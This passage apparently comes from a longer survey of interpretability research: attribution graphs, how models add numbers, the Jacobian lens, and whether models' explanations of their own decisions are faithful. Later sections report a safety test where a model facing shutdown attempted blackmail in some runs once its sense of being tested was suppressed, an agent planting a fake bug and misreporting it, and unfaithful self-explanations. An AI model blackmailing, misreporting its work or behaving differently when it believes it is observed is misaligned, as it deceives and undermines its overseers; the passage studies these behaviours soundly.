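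One of the four failures involves the refused applicant. If she keeps her own sum of 0 and gets her neighbour's difference of 1, the algorithm approves her, but the network gives her a score of 0.5. The algorithm is thus about 94% accurate as an account of the first network's steps and still gets a step wrong in her case. (That swap also sets h2 to −0.5, a value the unit never takes, so someone could dispute whether the test is fair.)

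Taking sums and differences amounts to rotating the axes, and analyzing a trained network often requires such a rotation. Geiger and his co-authors discuss networks trained on a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The solver sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to in just one. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to sets of neurons in the trained network, but they found a match after rotating the space of a hidden layer.

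How much translation to allow is an open question. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, it is trivially easy for an object to count as running a program. Requiring interventions to match makes this harder, and most work on language models also uses only linear translations, such as rotations. Near misses raise another question, because one can always build the exceptions into the algorithm. A version with the four failures written in would describe the first loan network better. Geiger and colleagues point out that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, since it lets people say that the network made a mistake on the exceptional input.

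### Building a graph of the steps

Patching tests a hypothesis that someone already has. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate hypotheses by drawing a graph of the steps behind one output.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron) process the information at each token. The researchers train a second network to imitate the MLP layers using features that are rarely active and, ideally, easy to interpret. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts what a layer will output instead of rebuilding the layer's activations, and each feature can contribute to every later layer. If x is the input at a given layer, the features there and the imitated output of layer ℓ are

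a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to 0.

To study one prompt, the researchers substitute these features for the MLP layers. They add a correction wherever the imitation is inexact, and they hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine what information moves where. With those parts fixed, the input to each feature is simply a sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

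a(s) × w(s→t)

the activity of s times the weight of the connection. An attribution graph draws the features as points and these contributions as links. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

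Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". In the original model, the researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was not the only one.

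### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen et al. gave the same model the sum 36 + 59. The graph shows two main routes to the answer. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

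The feature for the pair of digits works like an entry in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs an intermediate step like this. Before the threshold, the input to a feature is a part that depends on the first number plus a part that depends on the second, p(a) + q(b). For any such feature,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both of those totals are positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature is active for a sum that isn't 5. A feature that detects sums of 5 in general therefore can't come directly from the two numbers. It has to build on features for particular pairs.

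The researchers tested the graph by suppressing features in the model itself. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the whole last-digit route weakened, the rough estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit one would get by adding 9 to 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, however, while the same reasoning would give 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features disturbed the estimate but did not affect the last-digit route.

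The same digit-pair feature was also active in unexpected places, such as just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict 1995, the model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

### The model's own account

Lindsey and his co-authors then asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word. After it answered 95, they asked how it got that. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. They traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

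The reply justifies the answer well, because carrying the one is a valid method and anyone who follows it can confirm that the answer is 95. It is still a false account of how the model produced the answer. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, as the reply says, but the graph contains no carried 1, and the reply omits the model's rough estimate.

The separation of the two routes is better evidence against carrying than the answer 98, which someone who carried would also get for 39 + 59. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the result for the ones, so disabling the ones should disturb the tens. But the features for the rough size hardly changed. The evidence is limited, because the graph is incomplete and the example concerns one sum in one small model.

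Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which describe the school method. Its ability to add came from whatever weight changes improved its predictions, and these did not have to follow that method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the model as seemingly unaware of its own strategies. That may be right, but the model may also have described the school method because teachers ask "How did you get that?" when they want to see the working, and that method is the expected reply. The result shows that the reply was unfaithful, but not whether a different question would have produced a more accurate one.

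### Helixes and circles

Other researchers have described addition quite differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix. A helix is a coil, so a point's distance along it can encode a number's size, while its angle encodes a remainder. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T, and turning by a further 2πb/T gives

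2πa/T + 2πb/T = 2π(a + b)/T

which is the position of the sum. People do the same when they work out that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It doesn't find the answer by turning halfway round a circle, even though it represents the months on one.

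It does the addition on several circles at once. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the study from the company where much of the team works, gives the arithmetic:

| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder after dividing by 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Remainder after dividing by 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These three remainders don't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, so the model also uses circles with longer periods, such as 20, 50 and 100. A circle with period 100 could in principle represent every number up to 100, but neighbouring numbers lie very close together on it, and the short circles help separate them. When the researchers switched off the two neurons that handle odd and even, the model's probabilities shifted towards the neighbours of the right answer.

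The researchers used patching to test the two accounts. They copied the relevant values from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt. If the model had turned the month circle, those values would represent February and would not distinguish 2 from 14. The patched model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Patching from questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March. Patching in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, produced February.

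The method also helped locate errors. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the model always gets these questions right when the sum is 12 or less, but its accuracy is 36.3% over sums up to 96. For questions that the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues found the correct sum in 63% of their patches. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, the model could reach 30 but fail to convert it to a month. Attributing the answer to words in the question could not have separated the addition from the conversion.

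Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one MLP layer. Setting them to 0 cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that layer to 0 cut it only to 86%. The weakest evidence is an experiment in which the researchers tried to change the model's answer by moving its internal values to a new position on the circles. This worked only after they had enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". The study also doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

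### Whether these accounts conflict

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses rough sizes and last digits, and the other models use helixes or circles. Part of the difference could be real, since these are different models, but the accounts also describe different things, features in one case and positions on a curve in the other. A last digit is the remainder after division by 10, so a feature for "ends in 5" and a position on a circle of 10 may carry the same information. A rough size could likewise match a position along a helix or on a large circle. Ameisen et al. regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, though some important features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles.

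Causal abstraction gives a way to decide whether two accounts of one network conflict. Both can be correct if each correctly predicts the results of its own interventions, just as "the program sorts the list" and a line-by-line description of the sorting can both be true. They conflict when they predict different results for the same intervention, as the month circle and ordinary addition did. A table of digit pairs and a rotation might conflict in this way, because they get the last digit by different steps. To find out, someone would have to work out what each predicts for the same patch in the same model.

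The school method is not a coarser description of the same process, because it requires the tens digit to depend on a carried 1, and the interventions are evidence against that.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and his co-authors say that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their published cases are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, reports replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and others. The method still has limits, several of which come from the substitute network.

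For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest substitute had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing the MLP layers with the features gave the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts, after the easiest cases were excluded. Corrections added for each prompt make the outputs match exactly, but they appear in the graph as points with no inputs and no interpretation. In one test, a user asked for malicious software using scrambled spelling. Almost every point on the scrambled words was a correction, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

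Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. In one example, a model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but it did not show how the model picked out 1945, because that choice happened in the attention layers. The graphs also leave out inactive features, though a model sometimes gives an answer because something has suppressed a feature that would have prevented it.

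Even a substitute that copies the outputs perfectly might compute them differently, like the second loan network. To check, the researchers disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers, so the patching experiments in the original model matter more than the graph. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first took the feature for 6 + 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, and found the mistake by checking all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no way to check a feature labelled "harmful request" as completely.

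### Patterns in hidden reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Latent reasoning models replace some or all of that text with vectors, which they feed back in as input without turning them into words. Earlier studies found patterns in these vectors that look like reasoning. In a model called Coconut, the vectors seemed to represent a search along several routes through a network of links at once. In another, CODI, they seemed to contain the intermediate results of a calculation.

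Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same patterns in control models. One control had Coconut's training schedule but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the vectors that Coconut feeds back. It showed the search pattern just as clearly as Coconut and produced tokens matching the intermediate results more often than CODI did. So the patterns don't show that feeding vectors back produces a search or a calculation.

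The researchers also removed the latent thoughts and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Following links | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered training schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's apparent search made almost no difference to its success at following links, but its thoughts mattered a great deal for arithmetic, where one version did better without them. Removing thoughts can give misleading results because a network may have a backup route that takes over, so the researchers also copied thoughts from one problem into another. This had no effect on following links, but in arithmetic it could move the model back towards the answer to the original problem. The main experiments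 used GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, so larger models may behave differently. Aswal and colleagues conclude that people should treat latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

### Mechanisms that nobody would offer as reasons

Sometimes a traced mechanism resembles the reasons a person would give. Lindsey and his co-authors gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. In the graph, her symptoms led to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and those features led to the model's answer, visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor could give suspected pre-eclampsia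 as a reason for asking about visual disturbances, and that reason would also describe the model's computation faithfully, at least in outline.

The addition mechanisms are a harder case. A person might say "It's close to 92 and ends in 5", though more as a quick check than as a proof. Nobody would justify a February appointment to a patient by giving positions on circles of 2, 5 and 10, even though the evidence for those circles is much better than the evidence for most explanations that people find convincing.

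A valid justification is enough for a sum, even if the model reached the answer in another way, because anyone can check that 36 and 59 make 95. A refused borrower can't check the lender's decision like that, because no independent calculation shows whether she would have repaid. If the lender cites her debts, which would be a good reason to refuse her, she may spend a year paying them off even though they played no part in the network's decision.

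## Which internal contents a language model can put into words

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but it had actually used a rough estimate of the sum and the last digit. Perhaps neither was ever in a form it could have put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic proposed a way to investigate this by looking for verbalizable representations, which are internal representations that the model can readily turn into words. Most of their experiments use a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

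### The Jacobian lens

At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. If someone changes the list slightly at layer ℓ and token t, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final list at that token and at later ones. A table called the Jacobian gives the size of these effects, with one entry for how fast each final number changes with each earlier number. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

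J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

To read a list h from layer ℓ, they replace all the later layers with this average:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

The norm step rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. This procedure, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, outputs a ranking of words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

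Averaging across contexts separates what a representation is about from how the model uses it in a particular context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a push in some direction raises the score of "eight" by 2 in a question about spiders' legs and has no effect on "eight" in nine other contexts, but raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in all ten. The average effect is 0.2 for "eight" and 0.4 for "spider", so the lens labels the direction "spider", even though the largest single effect was on "eight".

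An older method, the logit lens, skips the later layers without correcting for them. It works well near the end of the model but gives mostly noise in earlier layers. Another, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer but tends to show the answer too early. On one question whose answer was "red", it gave "red" from the middle layers onward, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three methods on six sets of prompts with known unspoken steps, and the J-lens found the steps most reliably on all six.

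### The J-space

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, a row of W_U J(ℓ). There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could probably produce any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to vectors formed by adding positive multiples of at most k of these directions, where k is usually 25 or less.

The three directions at 120 degrees from the superposition example illustrate this. If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, and the point (0.8, 0.6) is on none of them. The nearest point on a ray is (0.8, 0), which is the J-space part of the original point, and the remainder is (0, 0.6). The J-space part has 64% of the squared length. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The J-space depends on k, though. If k were 2, the three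 directions would cover the whole plane and there would be no remainder. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of k somewhat arbitrary, but they chose it because about 25 directions are meaningfully active at a time.

### Swapping the concept that a model reports

Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens readout, and the model answered "Soccer". They then swapped two directions inside the model:

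h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the directions for the two words, c is the amount of each in h, and σ exchanges the two amounts. If the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), then h = (3, 1, 5) becomes (1, 3, 5), with the third number unchanged. After the amounts for "Soccer" and "Rugby" were exchanged, the model said it had thought of rugby.

This is unsurprising, because the lens is built from effects on output words. Directions that push the model towards saying "Rugby" ought to make it say "Rugby". A better test is whether other parts of the model's representation of rugby would work equally well. For this test, the researchers obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder,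 scaled both to the same size, and repeated the swaps with each.

Most of what the model represents about a concept such as rugby apparently does little to help the model name it. The J-space part of a concept vector held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, yet swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

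### Steps that the model does not write down

The lens readout can also include words that the model never outputs. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model outputs 8. "Spider" appears in the readout at intermediate layers, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes the answer to 6. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

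Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether the "spider" direction already contains a little "eight", which would let the "spider" swap change the answer directly. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has the answer.

They also split the representation of the unspoken step into two parts, this time using probes built from other prompts that implied the same step. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance. The table gives the success rates for both experiments:

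| What the researchers swapped | New concept in the top five answers | Answer to a two-step question changed |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The 28% is only weak evidence that the model also reasons with the remainder, because most of the effect disappeared when the researchers held the concept's J-space values at their normal level during the swap (last row). When those values were free to change, later layers probably used the remainder to rebuild the concept in the J-space, and the answer then depended on the rebuilt copy.

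Once a concept is in the J-space, the model can use it in different ways. Replacing "France" with "China" there changes the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such question types, swaps gave the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers mostly outside the J-space, or the directions for number words don't match the ones it calculates with.

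The lens does show larger intermediate results. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, in successively later layers. If the model cited 21 and 42 to explain its answer, it would probably be citing steps it had taken. The lens does not show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17, and that method could be as unfamiliar as the ones Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59.

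### Asking a model what someone has put there

If the contents of the J-space are reportable, a model should be able to name a concept inserted there. Gurnee and colleagues adapted a test from earlier research on introspection. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. While the model processed this message, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. The model named the inserted concept in most trials. The word did not appear at other points in the reply, so the insertion had not simply made it more likely everywhere. Inserting only the part of a concept outside the J-space produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

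The ability seems to depend on a small number of components. Some attention heads copy J-space contents especially strongly. Switching off the 1% of heads that copied them most strongly reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not reduce it.

False alarms are harder to judge from this experiment. When nothing had been inserted, the researchers began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, and the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was processing the question, so the word matched something in the J-space even though the claim that someone had implanted the thought was false. Because the researchers wrote that claim themselves, the result doesn't show how often a model would raise a false alarm unprompted. It does suggest that a model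 can name what is in its J-space without being able to identify how it got there, and an applicant who asks for the reason behind a decision wants to know both.

### Breaking lines without a reportable count

Language models can continue a text with a fixed line width and break each line in roughly the right place. To do this, a model must track how many characters are in the line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with three different tasks and looked for two-digit numbers and number words in the lens readout. They then repeated each task, replacing every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties.

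| Task | Positions where numbers appear | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks at about the right width | Line breaks in the same place |
| State the count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | More than 20 | F | S |

An exact swap would have turned 46 into 66. Results were similar across eleven passages. In the third task, the model never writes a number, but it has to hold "forty-six" in some form to find the F. The count therefore enters the J-space when the model has to state it or use it in a new way, but not when the model only has to break a line.

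The lens detects character counts in the other two tasks, so a general inability to detect them can't fully explain why it misses the count when the model continues the passage. The model might still represent the count in a different reportable form that the lens doesn't detect. The simplest explanation, though, is that the model uses the count without putting it into a form it could report.

A decision can therefore depend on information that was not in a form the model could put into words when it used it. If a user later asks for the line length, the model can bring the count into the J-space and answer correctly, but it will have put the count into that form in response to the question. Similarly, a language model that had sorted thousands of loan applications in training might come to use length of residence as automatically as it uses line length. Its J-space would then contain no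 mention of residence when it refused a loan. Nobody has shown this for loans, but Gurnee and colleagues raise the same possibility for harmful behaviour that a model has practised enough.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In another experiment, when the model processed Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French, and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The word was in the J-space and the model could have reported it, but the continuation didn't depend on it, just as no decision in the extended loan network depended on the spare unit for long residence.

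To test more broadly what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed much of it by deleting the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. With the strongest version of this treatment, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on finding answers in a text hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced steps it would otherwise have held internally.

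### Sayable contents that the model leaves out

Something can be in the J-space without appearing in the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. When it had a clear preference, they began its reply with the option it had rejected. Just after that opening, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens readout. In 88% of cases the model still argued for that option, so a reader would see only an argument in favour of it.

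In a safety test for blackmail, the same model plays an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before it had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

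Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the model's awareness of the test may partly explain its original good behaviour. That seems a fair reading of a 7% rate, since the model still refused in most of the altered runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong. An explanation that cited only its ethics would have been incomplete for some of the original runs, but nobody can tell from the text which ones.

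### Training a model on explanations it never gives

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 using a technique they call counterfactual reflection training.

They sampled 10,000 tasks, let the model work on each one, and stopped it at a random turn. They then asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do. To produce the answers, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones. They then trained the model to give these answers without seeing the principles. The training objective scored only the reflection, not the work on the task.

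In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. The model had to write a progress report. Another test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user. A language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

| | Fake-bug reports | Role-plays |
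|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, ethics words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, ethics words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Words like "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in the J-space before the trained model began its answer. The last two rows show the results after the researchers removed the directions for such words. On the fake-bug reports, nearly all of the improvement disappeared, which is good evidence that the new contents had caused it. On the role-plays, the removal made both models less honest, and the gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement on the role-plays must therefore have come from something else, perhaps J-space contents that weren't on the list of words.

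The fake-bug result is unusual among explanation methods because the explanation came before the decisions. The researchers trained the model to state a consideration, which then affected decisions the model made without stating anything. The model's reflections are not necessarily accurate accounts of its past behaviour, since the training rewarded good principles rather than faithful descriptions.

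### Limits of the lens

A J-lens readout is a list of single tokens. A concept without a one-token name may appear in pieces, such as "prompt" and "injection", or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. A reason is normally a claim, which a single word doesn't specify. For example, "debt" in the readout of a lender's model would be compatible with both "her debt is too high" and "her debt is not a problem". The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts and have not measured how often this happens.

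In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or the lens fails there. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, reports that a modified lens, the R-Lens, gives cleaner readings of earlier layers, which favours the second explanation for at least some of them. Other researchers are still working out why the original lens works. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the effects being averaged are concentrated in certain pairs of positions, and proposes discarding the rest as noise. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues that treats the lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the output. The two would be the same if activations were normally distributed, because the average slope of a function then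 equals the slope of its best linear fit.

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The experts mostly discuss the comparison with global workspace theory, which holds that people can report information once the brain has broadcast it to many specialised systems. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, find the similarities striking. They also expect the J-space to give only limited access to a model's own processing, and mention the false account of 36 + 59 as an example, though they say this has not yet been documented well enough.

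In a further experiment, the model received a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" direction in early J-space layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. The same word can therefore have different functions at different layers, and a readout alone doesn't show which function it has.

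Four other commentators, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form one connected system. The lens selects directions with large effects on later text, so their wide influence is not very surprising and might operate through many unrelated mechanisms. They also suspect that the J-space only approximates the representations the model uses, which may include a single one for "dog" where the vocabulary has "Dog", "DOG" and "chien". If they are right, a consideration's absence from the readout is weak evidence that it played no part.

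Work outside Anthropic supports the basic method more than the larger claims. In the published commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some findings on an openly available model. *JLence* is an independent reimplementation for models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians matched direct measurements of small changes to within 1–2%, which confirms the arithmetic but not the interpretation. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly. In one of these models, with text describing a boot striking a sphere but not using the word "ball", the lens gave a probability of 0.54 to the name of the sport, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the method has found something significant,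 but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the fact.

Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, and they don't know what causes a representation to enter it.

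## Explanations models write of their own decisions

People who want a language model's reasons usually ask for them. The model can write them before or after it decides, and the order limits how the text can relate to the decision. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, whereas the model produces a post-hoc rationale through further computation once the answer is already written.

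Suppose the lender replaces its small network with a language model that reads an application x and writes a decision y. The model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If it first writes a chain of thought r, the process is

r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

where ~ means that the model draws the text on the left using the probabilities on the right. If it decides first and then writes a rationale e, the process is

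y ~ p(y | x), then e ~ p(e | x, y)

Reasoning written before the decision is part of the input to it, so it can help cause the decision. But the application is also part of the input, and the model can use details in it that the reasoning leaves out. A rationale written after the decision can't have influenced it. The rationale could still be accurate, because the same weights process the same application again, or it could be a guess at why anyone would make that decision, like the false account of carrying the one in 36 + 59.

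### Inserting a thought

Editing a chain of thought can show whether it affects the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did this with three reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used 50 requests for lists that almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

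The researchers then inserted a first-person instruction into the model's own reasoning, telling it to leave that item out and giving a reason. The reason was either plausible (pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name) or extreme (Einstein was human and the model hated humans). The table shows how often the lists still included the expected item.

| Model | Nothing inserted | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
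|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

So text in the chain of thought can change the answer, but the inserted text was a direct order, and ordinary reasoning steps may matter less. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short or added mistakes to them. The answers depended on the text much more on some tasks than on others.

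### Asking for reasons first

If written reasoning can change a model's answer, asking for that reasoning can too. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the profile of an American renter or homeowner with a stated party affiliation, and asked them to answer as that person would about affordable housing planned an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. The models answered matched prompts in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and the explanation followed by the choice. Ninety sets of prompts, each with four questions about support and voting, gave 360 comparisons per model for each explanation format.

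| Model | Choices that changed when the explanation came after | Choices that changed when the explanation came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column serves as a baseline, because every run was a separate generation and some choices would have differed anyway. Explaining first clearly made a large difference for Qwen and Gemma. Phi's choices also changed often when the explanation came afterwards, so much of its 29.7% may not be due to the order.

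These changes may not show up in an average. When the models explained first, Gemma's mean score fell by 0.36 on a four-point scale, but Phi's hardly moved, because 15.3% of its choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive. All three models also mentioned distance in their explanations more often when they explained first, by 14 to 34 percentage points.

A lender can't find out why its model refused an applicant by running her application again and asking the model to explain its reasoning before it decides. The second run might approve her, and its reasons would be for a different decision. If the lender asks for reasoning before every decision, the reasoning is at least part of the procedure that produced the decision.

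### Why training favours plausible explanations

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Letters refusing a loan tend to cite debt or income, so a model that predicts such letters well will cite them too, even if it would base its own loan decisions on something else.

Later training often uses a reward model, a second network that scores responses roughly as people would. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) describe how training with a reward model could make explanations less faithful. Suppose a model changes its answer from A to B because the question mentions a professor who favours B. The reward model scores only the response and has no information that the answer changed. A response that argues for A and then defers to the professor may look confused and score lower than one that simply argues for B.

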